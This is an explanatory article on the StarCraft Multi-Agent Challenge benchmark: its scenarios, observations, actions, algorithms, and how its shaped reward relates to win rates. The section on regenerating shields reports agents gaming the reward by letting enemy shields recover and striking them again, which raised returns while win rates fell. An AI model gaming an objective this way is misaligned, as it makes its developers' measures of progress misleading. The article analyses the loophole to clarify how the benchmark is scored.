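# The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC): what its win rates and damage figures measure

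## Background: unit combat in StarCraft and teams of learning agents

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, used as a benchmark for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and a fixed script controls the whole opposing army. The main score is the share of battles that the learning team wins. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) proposed the benchmark as a common test for agents that must cooperate while each sees only its own surroundings.

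A full match of StarCraft II involves gathering resources, constructing buildings and raising an army. SMAC includes only micromanagement, the moment-to-moment control of individual units in combat.

### How units fight

Every unit has a number of hit points and dies when they reach zero. A Marine, the basic infantry unit of the human faction (the Terrans), has 45 hit points and removes 6 from its target with each shot, according to the figures Leroy, Pisane and Ernst (2022) give for their StarCraft experiments in *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*. Marines can shoot from a distance, up to the range of their weapon, while melee units must stand next to their target. After each attack, a unit must wait briefly before it can attack again, a delay that players call the cooldown.

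Units of the Protoss, an alien faction, have a shield as well as health. A Stalker, which shoots, has 80 points of each, while a Zealot, which fights hand to hand, has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Damage goes to the shield first. The shield recharges fairly quickly out of combat, but health does not recharge. In *Game Guide*, a set of tips on the website of the game's maker, Blizzard, Nebu therefore advises players to pull a Protoss unit back just before its shield runs out and send it in again later.

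Some other units regenerate health constantly and some never do, according to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which describes a rebuilt version of SMAC that runs without the commercial game. Marines never regenerate, but a Medivac, a flying Terran support unit, can heal them as long as its energy lasts, Nebu notes. With shields, regeneration and healing, an army can lose more health and shield points over a battle than it had at the start.

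The central tactic is focus fire, in which several units attack one enemy until it dies, then move to the next. It works because a wounded unit deals as much damage as a healthy one. Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)*, a page in a wiki written by players, gives the example of two Stalkers, which deal more damage if both are wounded than if one is unhurt and the other is dead.

A fight between three red Marines and three blue ones shows the size of the effect. All six are in range of each other and fire at the same moments. A Marine has 45 hit points and loses six per shot, so killing one takes eight shots. The red Marines all shoot the same enemy, while each blue Marine picks a different opponent and keeps shooting until that opponent dies.

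| After volley | Health removed by red | Health removed by blue | Red Marines alive | Blue Marines alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 54 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 126 | 99 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 135 | 105 | 2 | 0 |

After three volleys, blue has removed more health than red, because red fired 54 points of damage at a Marine with only 45 health. But blue has two Marines left and red still has three. After six volleys, the two teams have removed the same amount of health, but red has almost won. If red had spread its fire as blue did, all six Marines would have died on the eighth volley.

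Red's nine surplus points are overkill, damage beyond what a kill requires, and the waste grows with the size of the army. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2016) set fifteen Marines against sixteen in the original StarCraft, where a Marine has 40 hit points and seven shots kill it. If all fifteen fire at one target, eight shots are wasted. Two groups of seven, each firing at a different target, would kill two Marines in the same volley, but every unit would have to know which group it was in.

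Focus fire can also backfire when the target is hard to reach. Nebu's *Game Guide* warns that a unit with no clear path to its target wastes time walking when it could be shooting something nearer, and that a whole group may chase one retreating enemy.

In kiting, a unit shoots, steps away from its pursuer while its weapon cools down, then stops and shoots again. It loses nothing by moving because it cannot fire during the cooldown anyway. Nebu describes kiting as mostly used by ranged units against melee units, which have to keep walking and seldom or never attack. One SMAC scenario, three Stalkers against five Zealots, more or less requires it.

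### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent normally learns these tactics from experience. It follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network that starts with random weights. The agent plays episodes, which here are single battles that end when an army is dead or time runs out. At each step it receives a number called the reward, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

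Most algorithms train on a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Leroy and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away is weighted at about 37%. Michalski and colleagues report results as the plain sum of rewards, with γ equal to 1.

Many of the algorithms learn action values. The value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Q-learning, which Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018), in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, set out among the standard methods, computes an error after every step,

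δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves the estimate so as to shrink it. Here s′ is the situation the agent has landed in, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Once the values are good, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest one.

The agent also has to try random actions to discover good ones. In Leroy and colleagues' experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first two million steps. Usunier and colleagues thought this kind of exploration suited StarCraft poorly, because random orders mostly disorganise the units, which then lose quickly and learn little. Researchers normally turn off random actions in evaluation battles.

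A training run is one complete training of an algorithm from one random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the random choices made during training, so another run with a different seed produces a different policy, sometimes a much weaker one. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) trained each of their algorithms 35 times on each battle scenario. With five Marines a side, their main algorithm won 81% of battles on average, and its best agents won 95%.

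### Teams with one reward and many viewpoints

In a cooperative problem, all agents receive the same reward. A Marine that wanders off and dies while its four teammates win still receives the reward for winning, and the shared reward does not indicate that it contributed nothing. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Each agent also observes only the units within a certain distance, so it cannot tell whether a missing teammate is out of range or dead.

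A single controller that saw everything and commanded every unit would avoid much of this, but the number of joint actions it could choose from grows exponentially with the number of units. If each unit has eight possible actions, three units have 512 joint actions and ten have more than a billion.

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan and colleagues write it as the tuple G = ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩.

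| Symbol | Definition | In a battle |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Position, health, shield and cooldown of every unit on the map |
| U | The actions of one agent | Move, stop, attack a particular enemy |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the state and all agents' actions | Movement and damage in the game engine, and the enemy's behaviour |
| r | The reward shared by the team | In SMAC's default setting, points for damage, kills and victory |
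| Z and O | The possible observations, and the function that assigns one to each agent | What a given Marine has within sight |
| n | The number of agents | Five, for a team of five Marines |
| γ | The discount factor | The weight of later rewards against earlier ones |

Each agent a has a policy πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ), the probability that it takes action uᵃ given its own history τᵃ of observations and actions.

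Leroy and colleagues show that a game between two learning teams becomes a Dec-POMDP when one team's policy is fixed, because that team is then part of the environment. The Dec-POMDP therefore includes the opponent script in the transition function P instead of giving the enemy its own symbol. Changing the script changes the problem, even on the same map with the same units.

Agents must fight using local information, but they train in a simulator that can reveal the full state. Many algorithms take advantage of this, an approach called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use the position and health of every unit and the histories of all agents. After training, each agent's policy receives only that agent's own history.

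The simplest algorithms don't use this help. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns its own action values and treats its teammates as part of the environment, even though their behavior keeps changing as they learn. IPPO applies the same idea to PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly and limits how far each update can move them.

Value factorisation methods learn a value for the whole team, Qₜₒₜ, and build it out of one value Qₐ per agent. VDN adds the individual values up. QMIX feeds them into a mixing network whose weights depend on the full state and are never negative, which guarantees ∂Qₜₒₜ/∂Qₐ ≥ 0. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's, so agents that each pick their own best action also pick the joint action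 with the highest Qₜₒₜ, without communicating. QMIX cannot represent team values that violate this constraint, and Rashid and colleagues cite later work in which this keeps it from learning the best policy.

Policy-gradient methods such as COMA and MAPPO adjust action probabilities using a critic, a second network that estimates returns and is needed only in training. COMA, introduced by Foerster and colleagues, handles credit assignment one agent at a time. It compares the estimated return of the team's actions with the average estimated return over all the actions that agent could have taken, weighted by the agent's own policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. MAPPO is PPO with a critic that receives information about the whole team.

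### StarCraft battles before SMAC

Several groups trained agents on StarCraft combat between 2016 and 2018, and nearly every group built its own version of the task. Usunier and colleagues used the original StarCraft, with battles between groups of Marines, flying Wraiths, or a mix of Zealots and Dragoons, a ranged Protoss unit. Their controller received information about the whole battlefield and gave the units orders one at a time, taking into account the orders it had already given. The reward was damage dealt minus damage taken. They said a human expert could win all of these battles against the built-in opponent.

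Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, let their agents exchange information through the network during the battle and gave them continuous actions, such as the angle and distance of an attack. Shao and colleagues used simpler actions. Their units could move in eight directions or attack, and an attack always hit the enemy in range with the fewest hit points. They reported win rates of 100% in small battles, but much of focus fire was already built into the attack action, so the agents had less of it to learn.

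Foerster and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They cut each unit's field of view down to its firing range, which also took away a built-in command that walks a unit up to a distant enemy and then attacks. They tested a simple hand-written rule that moves units forward into range and focuses their fire on one enemy after another. With five Marines a side, the rule won 98% of battles with the full view and 66% with the restricted one. With three a side, its win rate fell from 74% to 35%. The rule's tactics were the same in both cases, and the drop is larger than many of the differences between learning algorithms in the same paper.

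That makes the COMA paper's comparison with earlier work hard to interpret. In the battle of two Dragoons and three Zealots a side, the best COMA agents won 65%, against 90% for the controller of Usunier and colleagues, which had the full view and the built-in command. With five Wraiths a side, COMA won 98% against 74%, but the older figure came from a policy trained on a larger map. Neither gap can be attributed to the algorithm alone. The COMA paper left out the most similar earlier work, which also used decentralised agents, because it had not reported absolute win rates.

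In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues observed that researchers across multi-agent learning kept proposing one-off environments, some too simple and some tuned to the algorithm under test. Research on single agents, by contrast, had shared benchmarks such as a standard collection of Atari games.

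## The 2019 benchmark: scenarios, observations, actions and rules

Samvelyan and colleagues released SMAC in February 2019 together with PyMARL, a code library containing QMIX, COMA and other algorithms, so other groups could start from the same code. They chose cooperative problems partly because they are easier to evaluate. When agents have conflicting goals, a score depends on which opponents the evaluator picks, whereas every team in SMAC faces the same scripted enemy.

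In their 2020 journal article, Rashid and colleagues listed the features they wanted the benchmark to share with real problems such as self-driving cars. Agents have limited information, teams have up to 27 members of different types, and winning takes a long sequence of closely coordinated actions. The battles also involve randomness, since the enemy behaves differently from one battle to the next and the wait between shots varies. In *SMACv2* (2022), which presents a successor benchmark, Ellis, Cook and colleagues argued that this randomness was too small to matter in most scenarios.

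### Single battles instead of the full game

Shortly before SMAC appeared, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional player at the full game of StarCraft II. AlphaStar was a single learning agent that controlled every unit in its army, whereas SMAC gives each unit its own agent, as Smith, Samvelyan and Rashid explain in *Solving AI Challenges by Playing StarCraft*, a guest article for the chip maker Nvidia.

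Unlike human players, SMAC's agents receive numbers such as health and coordinates directly from the game engine and send orders to individual units by ID number. Samvelyan and colleagues said they did not intend SMAC for training agents to play full matches. A high SMAC score is therefore not evidence of skill at StarCraft II as a whole. AlphaStar's victories also did not show whether separate agents with local views could win SMAC's battles.

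The smaller task is also much cheaper. Rashid and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours for each training run, using ordinary gaming graphics cards.

### The scenarios

The first version of the SMAC paper listed 22 scenarios, and a later version cut them to the 14 below. Scenario names abbreviate the units, so 5m_vs_6m is five Marines against six. Several scenarios involve the Zerg, an insect-like faction. Zerglings are its basic melee units, Hydralisks shoot, Banelings run at their targets and explode, and a Spine Crawler is a defensive structure. The Colossus is a very large Protoss unit, and the Marauder is a Terran infantry unit that hits harder than a Marine. The time limits come from D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, an online catalogue of the maps.

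| Scenario | Allied units | Enemy units | Type | Time limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | Symmetric | 120 |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | Symmetric | 150 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | Symmetric | 180 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Asymmetric | 70 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | Asymmetric | 150 |
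| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | Asymmetric | 180 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Asymmetric | 170 |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | Asymmetric | 180 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | Micro-trick: alternating fire | 300 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Micro-trick: kiting | 250 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Micro-trick: focus fire | 150 |
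| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | Micro-trick: positioning | 200 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | Micro-trick: positioning | 400 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Micro-trick: walling off | 400 |

In a symmetric scenario the two armies are identical, and in an asymmetric one the enemy has one or more extra units. A micro-trick scenario calls for a particular tactic. The designers classed bane_vs_bane as a micro-trick scenario, even though its armies are equal, because they thought positioning decided it. Some of these scenarios came from *StarCraft Master*, a series of challenge missions that Blizzard published for human players in 2012.

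Every battle in a scenario starts with the same units in the same places at full health. The script orders the enemy army to attack. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so a team cannot succeed just by surviving.

Samvelyan and colleagues wanted each scenario to require at least one micromanagement technique. They also ran a fixed heuristic, with no learning, for 1,000 battles per scenario, and its results partly check whether the scenarios meet that aim. The heuristic won 90% of battles on 2s3z, 81% on 1c3s5z and 42% on 3s5z, the three symmetric scenarios. It also won 43% on bane_vs_bane and 12% on 10m_vs_11m, but 0% on the other nine, which suggests that those nine need more than simple rules.

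The code repository still holds nine further scenarios: 3m, 8m, 25m, MMM, 8m_vs_9m, 2m_vs_1z, 3s_vs_3z, 3s_vs_4z and so_many_baneling. Later papers can therefore choose from 23 scenarios in total. Ellis and colleagues, for example, describe SMAC as a set of 14 scenarios but also test algorithms on 8m_vs_9m. D4MARL rates six of the nine extra scenarios as easy, compared with four of the 14 in the table, so including the nine will tend to raise the average score.

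### What an agent observes

Each agent observes a circle around its unit with a radius of 9, the sight range. For every living ally and enemy inside the circle, it receives the distance, relative x and y position, health, shield and unit type. It also receives its own health, shield and type, and can receive the last actions of visible allies and the height and walkability of the ground at eight surrounding points. The environment divides each value by its maximum and lists the other units in a fixed order by ID number.

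The observation does not distinguish a dead ally from a distant one. It also omits weapon cooldowns, including the agent's own. An agent can work out from its past actions whether it can fire again, but only roughly, because the delay between shots varies randomly. Most SMAC agents therefore use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX agents with and without this memory on three scenarios, with 12 runs of each, and found that its benefit varied widely. The median win rate was 100% with memory and 10% without it on 2s_vs_1sc, 100% and 85% on 3s_vs_3z, and 100% for both versions on so_many_baneling.

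In their main experiments, the same researchers left out the allies' last actions and the terrain features, so their published scores are based on a shorter observation than the full one they describe.

During training, the learning algorithm can also use a central state that covers the whole map. This state contains the features of all units, the last action of every agent, the cooldowns of allied units and the energy that Medivacs have left for healing. Unit positions are measured from the centre of the map. Enemy cooldowns are not included, so even the central state does not fully describe the battle.

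### What an agent can do

At each step, a living agent can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a specific enemy. A Medivac heals a specific ally instead of attacking. A dead agent can take only an empty action, "no-op", which living agents cannot use.

The number of actions grows with the number of enemies, because each unit has four moves, stop, no-op and one attack action per enemy. A Stalker in 2s_vs_1sc, which has one enemy, therefore has seven actions. A Colossus in 2c_vs_64zg has 70, of which 64 are choices of target.

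An agent can attack only enemies within a shooting range of 6. The environment enforces this with a mask, a list of the actions valid at that moment. The sight range is longer, so a unit normally sees an enemy before it can shoot and has to move closer first. The limit also keeps agents from relying on attack-move, the built-in walk-and-attack command that Foerster and colleagues had also removed.

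Some of that automation remains, because all units in SMAC have the same shooting range, whatever their real weapons. Ellis and colleagues point out that a unit ordered to attack a target beyond its real range will approach it first, so the game still handles the last part of a Zealot's approach. When they switched to the units' real ranges in SMACv2, they kept a minimum of 2 because attacking was otherwise too difficult for melee units.

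The original values are still in use. *MUTE* (2026), a paper on reducing communication between agents, describes the same four moves, sight range of 9 and shooting range of 6.

Samvelyan and colleagues also turned off the allied units' automatic fighting. In an ordinary game of StarCraft II, an idle unit shoots back when attacked, without an order from the player. If this behavior had been left on, agents that had learned nothing would still fight, and the win rate would partly measure the game's own code. They wanted agents to discover tactics for themselves, so they made copies of the allied units and changed two settings, one to stop units from picking targets on their own and one to stop them from responding to attacks.

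Enemy units keep their normal reflexes. If an agent chooses "stop" next to a Zealot, its unit stands still while the Zealot kills it.

### Two scenarios and their intended tactics

In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers face five Zealots. The Stalkers have 480 points of health and shields in total, and the Zealots have 750. Zealots are also especially effective against Stalkers at close range. Rashid and colleagues thought the Stalkers could win only by kiting, which means leading the Zealots around the map and killing them one after another.

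A Stalker can attack a Zealot once the distance between them falls to 6. The Stalker's agent must time each shot and retreat without observing the cooldown, and it can move in only four directions. It also has to avoid running into the other Zealots.

The three agents do best if they keep shooting the same Zealot, because its shield recharges when they stop. They can't communicate to agree on a target, so they must infer each other's choices from what they observe.

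Two easier scenarios in the repository, 3s_vs_3z and 3s_vs_4z, call for the same tactic. Samvelyan and colleagues saw better kiting in some situations on 3s_vs_5z than on 3s_vs_4z, but worse results overall. They suspected that this was because longer battles make it harder for the algorithm to work out which actions led to the result.

In the corridor scenario, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which are individually much weaker but can surround them in the open. The designers expected the Zealots to move first to the map's narrow passage and block it. Only a few Zerglings could then attack at once, and none could come from behind.

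This plan is hard to find by trial and error because it brings no benefit until the Zealots have walked to the passage. In the first experiments, the agents only damaged whatever enemies they met, which earned some reward without winning.

Later agents won, but often in other ways. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a team that split in two. One or two Zealots drew most of the Zerglings to the other side of the map and died there, while the rest of the team hid in a corner and killed the few that came for them. The remaining Zerglings stood waiting at the far end, where the hidden group attacked them from behind, one by one. *S2RL* (2022) describes a similar plan, in which a single Zealot left the team to occupy most of the enemies while its teammates killed the remaining enemies.

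Michalski and colleagues observed behaviour closer to the designers' idea in SMAClite, their rebuilt version of the benchmark, where the Zealots formed a line that kept the Zerglings from surrounding them. These accounts describe selected behaviour from trained agents, so they do not establish how common each tactic is, but they do show that a team can win corridor without learning to hold a choke point. The decoy plan works partly because the scripted Zerglings chase the bait and then wait, which a more alert opponent might not do.

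### Rules for comparable scores

Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers to leave the evaluation environment unchanged, to avoid the mismatched set-ups of earlier StarCraft experiments. The rules cover observations, the central state, actions, game mechanics, map files, enemy AI difficulty, time limits and the frame-skipping rate, which determines how much game time passes between an agent's decisions.

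Execution must be decentralised, so agents may not use the central state or each other's observations in test battles. During training, they may even share network parameters. In the designers' experiments, every agent used a copy of the same network, with an ID number in the input to tell the agents apart. "One agent per unit" therefore means that each agent has its own information and makes its own decisions, even if the agents learned together.

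The early version of the paper prohibited changes to the observations but allowed researchers to add or remove certain features with switches in the code, so two papers could follow the rules and still give their agents different information. Researchers could also adjust the reward, although the designers strongly discouraged tuning it to individual scenarios. In the 2020 article, Rashid and colleagues encouraged everyone to use the default reward and no longer listed optional observation features among the permitted changes.

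The enemy AI plays at level 7, "very difficult". Both papers state that this setting "does significantly impact" how the enemy controls its units in combat. The word "not" may be missing after "does", because the sentence begins with "however" and would make better sense as a qualification. Either way, the label is a poor guide to how well the enemy fights, since StarCraft's difficulty levels also apply to full matches.

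Updates to StarCraft II can change the results even when researchers follow every rule. WhiRL, the Oxford group behind the benchmark, warns in its *SMAC* code repository that performance is not always comparable between versions of the game. The SMAC paper's scores come from version 4.6.2.69232, not the later 4.10. WhiRL also tells users of the current code not to compare their results with the data it released from its original training runs, because changes to the game have made those runs outdated.

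## How a battle is scored: wins, reward, damage dealt and damage taken

Researchers train SMAC teams on the return and judge them by their win rate. Some also use damage statistics that StarCraft II itself records. Wins, return and damage dealt tend to rise together as a team improves, but a team can collect more than 90% of the maximum return and still lose every battle.

### Wins, defeats and timeouts

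A team wins by destroying every enemy unit before the time limit. It loses if all its own units die first, or if time runs out while any enemy is alive. Samvelyan and colleagues define the test win rate as the percentage of test battles that a team wins.

The margin of a win or loss doesn't affect the win rate. In 3m, where three Marines fight three others, a win with one badly wounded Marine left counts the same as a win with all three alive, and a narrow loss counts the same as a loss in which the team never fired.

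After each step, the SMAC interface in MindSpore, a machine learning library, returns whether the team has won, how many allies are dead and how many enemies are dead. The win rate uses only the first of these, but researchers working on tactical measures in 2025 also scored unit survival.

### The shaped reward

By default, agents train on a shaped reward, which gives them credit for progress during the battle. At each step, the environment counts the health and shield points the enemy army has just lost, then adds 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the same two bonuses, so they were still in use six years after SMAC's release.

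The environment then rescales these raw points. As Michalski and colleagues explain, it divides them by the largest total available in the scenario and multiplies by 20. If the enemy army starts with H points of health and shields and has n units, the largest total is

M = H + 10n + 200,

and the reward at step t is

rₜ = (20 / M) × (|Dₜ + 10Kₜ| + 200Wₜ).

Here Dₜ is the drop in the enemies' combined health and shields during the step, and Kₜ is the number of enemies killed. Wₜ is 1 on the step in which the team wins and 0 on all others. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, which matters only when enemies regain more health and shields than they lose.

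The formula compares health before and after each step, so damage beyond a unit's remaining health earns nothing. If a Marine has three hit points left and a six-damage shot kills it, Dₜ rises by three. The formula also does not identify who caused the damage, so an enemy Baneling that blows itself up should earn the team points for the health it loses and for its death.

The reward excludes allied losses, so a team that wins with one survivor can earn the same return as a team that wins unharmed.

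### Two defeats with very different returns

In 3m, the enemy Marines have 3 × 45 = 135 hit points, so M = 135 + 30 + 200 = 365. Suppose a team kills two of them, leaves the third with a single hit point and then loses. It has earned 134 raw points for damage and 20 for kills:

(134 + 20) × 20 / 365 ≈ 8.4.

In practice the return would be 8.3, because Marines remove six points per shot and the third enemy would have at least three left.

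In 2c_vs_64zg, two Colossi fight 64 Zerglings with 35 hit points each. The largest total is 2,240 + 640 + 200 = 3,080. A team that kills 63 Zerglings and never touches the last one earns 2,205 points for damage and 630 for kills:

(2,205 + 630) × 20 / 3,080 ≈ 18.4.

If both teams lose every battle in this way, both have a win rate of zero, but their returns differ. This is because the winning bonus is always 200 raw points, while the points for damage and kills grow with the enemy army. The table below shows the effect in six scenarios. The last column gives the return of a team that loses with one enemy left on a single point of health, ignoring healing and regeneration.

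| Scenario | Enemy health and shields | Kill bonuses | Largest total M | Winning bonus as share of M | Return of the narrowest defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 135 | 30 | 365 | 55% | 8.4 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 270 | 60 | 530 | 38% | 12.0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 750 | 50 | 1,000 | 20% | 15.8 |
| corridor | 840 | 240 | 1,280 | 16% | 16.7 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 1,350 | 300 | 1,850 | 11% | 17.7 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2,240 | 640 | 3,080 | 6% | 18.6 |

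A mean return therefore reveals more about the win rate in some scenarios than in others. Without regeneration, each win adds exactly 20 to the total, and each defeat adds something between zero and the figure in the last column, here called L. For a win rate w, the mean return R must satisfy

20w ≤ R ≤ 20w + L(1 − w).

A mean return of 14 in 3m implies a win rate between 48% and 70%. In 2c_vs_64zg, a mean return of 18 is compatible with any win rate from 0% to 90%. All scenarios have the same nominal maximum return of 20, but averaging returns across them mixes these different relationships between return and win rate.

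### Regenerating shields

Protoss shields recharge when a unit is out of combat, so the enemy army can end a step with more points than it had before, which makes Dₜ negative. According to *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on a learning algorithm of that name, SMAC's code takes the absolute value of damage plus kill bonuses to keep the reward positive. If enemies regain 10 points in a step and lose none, the team earns 10 raw points, the same as if it had dealt 10 points of damage.

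Without the absolute value, regeneration would cancel out over a battle. The team would earn 50 points for stripping a Zealot's shield, lose 50 while the shield recharged and earn 50 for stripping it again. Its total for damage could never exceed the enemies' initial health and shields. With the absolute value, the raw return for a whole battle is

H₀ − H₁ + 10K + 200W + 2N,

where H₀ and H₁ are the enemies' total points at the start and end, K is the number of kills and W is 1 for a win. N collects the steps in which Dₜ + 10Kₜ was negative and adds up those amounts without their minus signs. Regeneration raises the return only in such steps. If the team meanwhile does more damage to other enemies, the regained points reduce its reward.

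In 3s_vs_5z, M is 1,000, so each raw point is worth 0.02. Stripping one Zealot's 50-point shield earns 1 point of return, and letting it recharge fully earns another. Two such cycles earn 4 points, the same as the winning bonus. If a team could complete two cycles on each of the five Zealots within 250 steps, it would reach a return of 20 without killing any of them.

Agents have found this loophole. When they had a chance to kill Protoss units, they repeatedly let the shields recover and then attacked again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Mikayel Samvelyan's first-hand account of this, along with other cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems.

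Later evidence suggests that the loophole stayed open in the public version, although Dharna and colleagues write that a patch closed it. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a training run on 3s_vs_5z in which the mean return rose while the win rate fell, because the agents were letting enemy shields regenerate and then damaging them again for more reward. Michalski and colleagues still warned in 2023 that regeneration could push returns above 20. The absolute value in the reward calculation cannot be the patch, because it increases the reward for each cycle of damage and regeneration.

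It is less clear how much this harms ordinary training. *UneVEn* suggests that agents may learn less well if they are rewarded when enemies recover. It compares the default reward with a version that keeps the minus sign, using VDN and QMIX. The results differed little on most maps, but the version with the minus sign did better on some.

Keeping the sign would not remove the incentive entirely, because most algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about 61% of its value, so an agent that strips a shield now and loses the same points 50 steps later still gains about 39% of them. The agent could therefore benefit from repeating the cycle, though much less than under the default, and each cycle delays the reward for winning.

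### Subtracting allied losses

SMAC also has an option that penalises the team for its own losses. With this option, the raw reward before the winning bonus becomes

Dₜ + 10Kₜ − p(Lₜ + 10Aₜ),

where Lₜ is the health and shields that the allied army lost in the step and Aₜ is the number of allies killed. The weight p is 0.5 unless the researcher changes it, so an allied hit point counts half as much as an enemy one. The option also drops the absolute value. Setting p to zero therefore does not restore the default reward.

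The documentation in the SMAC repository describes the default reward differently. It also lists damage received, allied deaths and a possible penalty for losing the battle. The 2019 paper mentions only damage dealt, kills and victory, which agrees with *UneVEn*'s account of the code. A researcher who relied on the documentation alone could easily misreport the reward the agents trained on.

The weight p on a team's own losses can decide whether it learns to fight. Suppose a beginner team in 3m kills one Marine and loses all three of its own. Under the default it earns 55 raw points, so it has a reason to attack. With p = 1 it earns 55 − 165 = −110, so it would score higher by running away for as long as it can avoid the enemy.

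In the *UneVEn* experiments, VDN and QMIX won almost all battles on the maps in one comparison with p = 0.5. With p = 1, they and several newer methods failed on many maps, while the paper's own algorithm did better. The paper attributes the failures to relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an attack by its average result while its teammates still act almost at random, so it learns to avoid an attack that would succeed if everyone joined in.

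### Other rewards with the same names

SMAC's sparse reward is simpler, giving +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing during the battle. But papers and code libraries use "sparse" and "dense" for several different rewards.

In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the sparse reward is +1 when all enemies are dead, with no penalty for defeat. The dense reward gives an agent +1 for damaging an enemy and −1 when its own health falls, plus 200 for victory. The "sparse" reward in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is given much more often, because teams still get 10 points for each kill, though none for damage. A team can therefore earn rewards in a battle it loses.

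DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, scores a win as 1 and a defeat as 0. For training it adds a "fake reward", which is enemy health lost minus allied health lost, plus 20 points per kill and 200 for victory. It reports the sum of this training reward as the evaluation return, so that figure is not a win rate. Its sample settings for the 3s5z map turn on SMAC's positive-only option, which ignores allied losses, so the reward under those settings may not match the documented formula.

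| Reward | Damage to enemies | Damage to allies | Each kill | Result of the battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, default | Points removed | Ignored | +10 | +200 for a win |
| SMAC, sparse | None | None | None | +1 or −1 |
| *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dense | +1 | −1 | None | +200 for a win |
| *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sparse | None | None | None | +1 for a win |
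| DI-engine, training | Points removed | Points subtracted | +20 | +200 for a win |

Returns from different rows can't be compared, even on the same map, but win rates can, as long as the researchers left the test battles unchanged, because a win means the same thing whatever reward the agents trained on.

### Damage figures from the game itself

StarCraft II keeps its own statistics, which programs can read through Blizzard's interface. *SMAC-R1* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses such statistics as feedback for language models that write battle scripts. It lists a score, damage dealt, damage taken to health and damage absorbed by shields. The last two add up to the total damage taken. Marines have no shields, so all the damage they take is to health.

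"Score" is the least informative of these names. Blizzard's interface allows a map to define its own score. In ordinary matches, the score is the sum of a player's unspent resources and the value of their units and buildings. SMAC battles have no economy, so this kind of score would mainly reflect the value of the surviving army. It would not rise when a unit wounds an enemy, and it is unrelated to the return of up to 20 that SMAC calculates. Deng and colleagues give no formula for the score they mention, so it is unclear which kind they used.

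The interface describes damage dealt only as the sum of damage to the opponent, so it is unclear whether the figure includes overkill, meaning damage beyond a unit's remaining health. Eight shots worth 48 points of damage kill a Marine, which has 45 hit points. Killing three Marines therefore adds 144 points to damage dealt if the game counts every shot in full, or 135 if it counts only the health removed, as SMAC's reward does.

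The game's interface totals healing separately, so healing should not reduce the figure for damage taken. If a Marine loses 30 hit points and a Medivac restores 20, that figure should be 30. The allied loss term in SMAC's optional reward would add up to only 10 before weighting, because it is calculated from changes in health.

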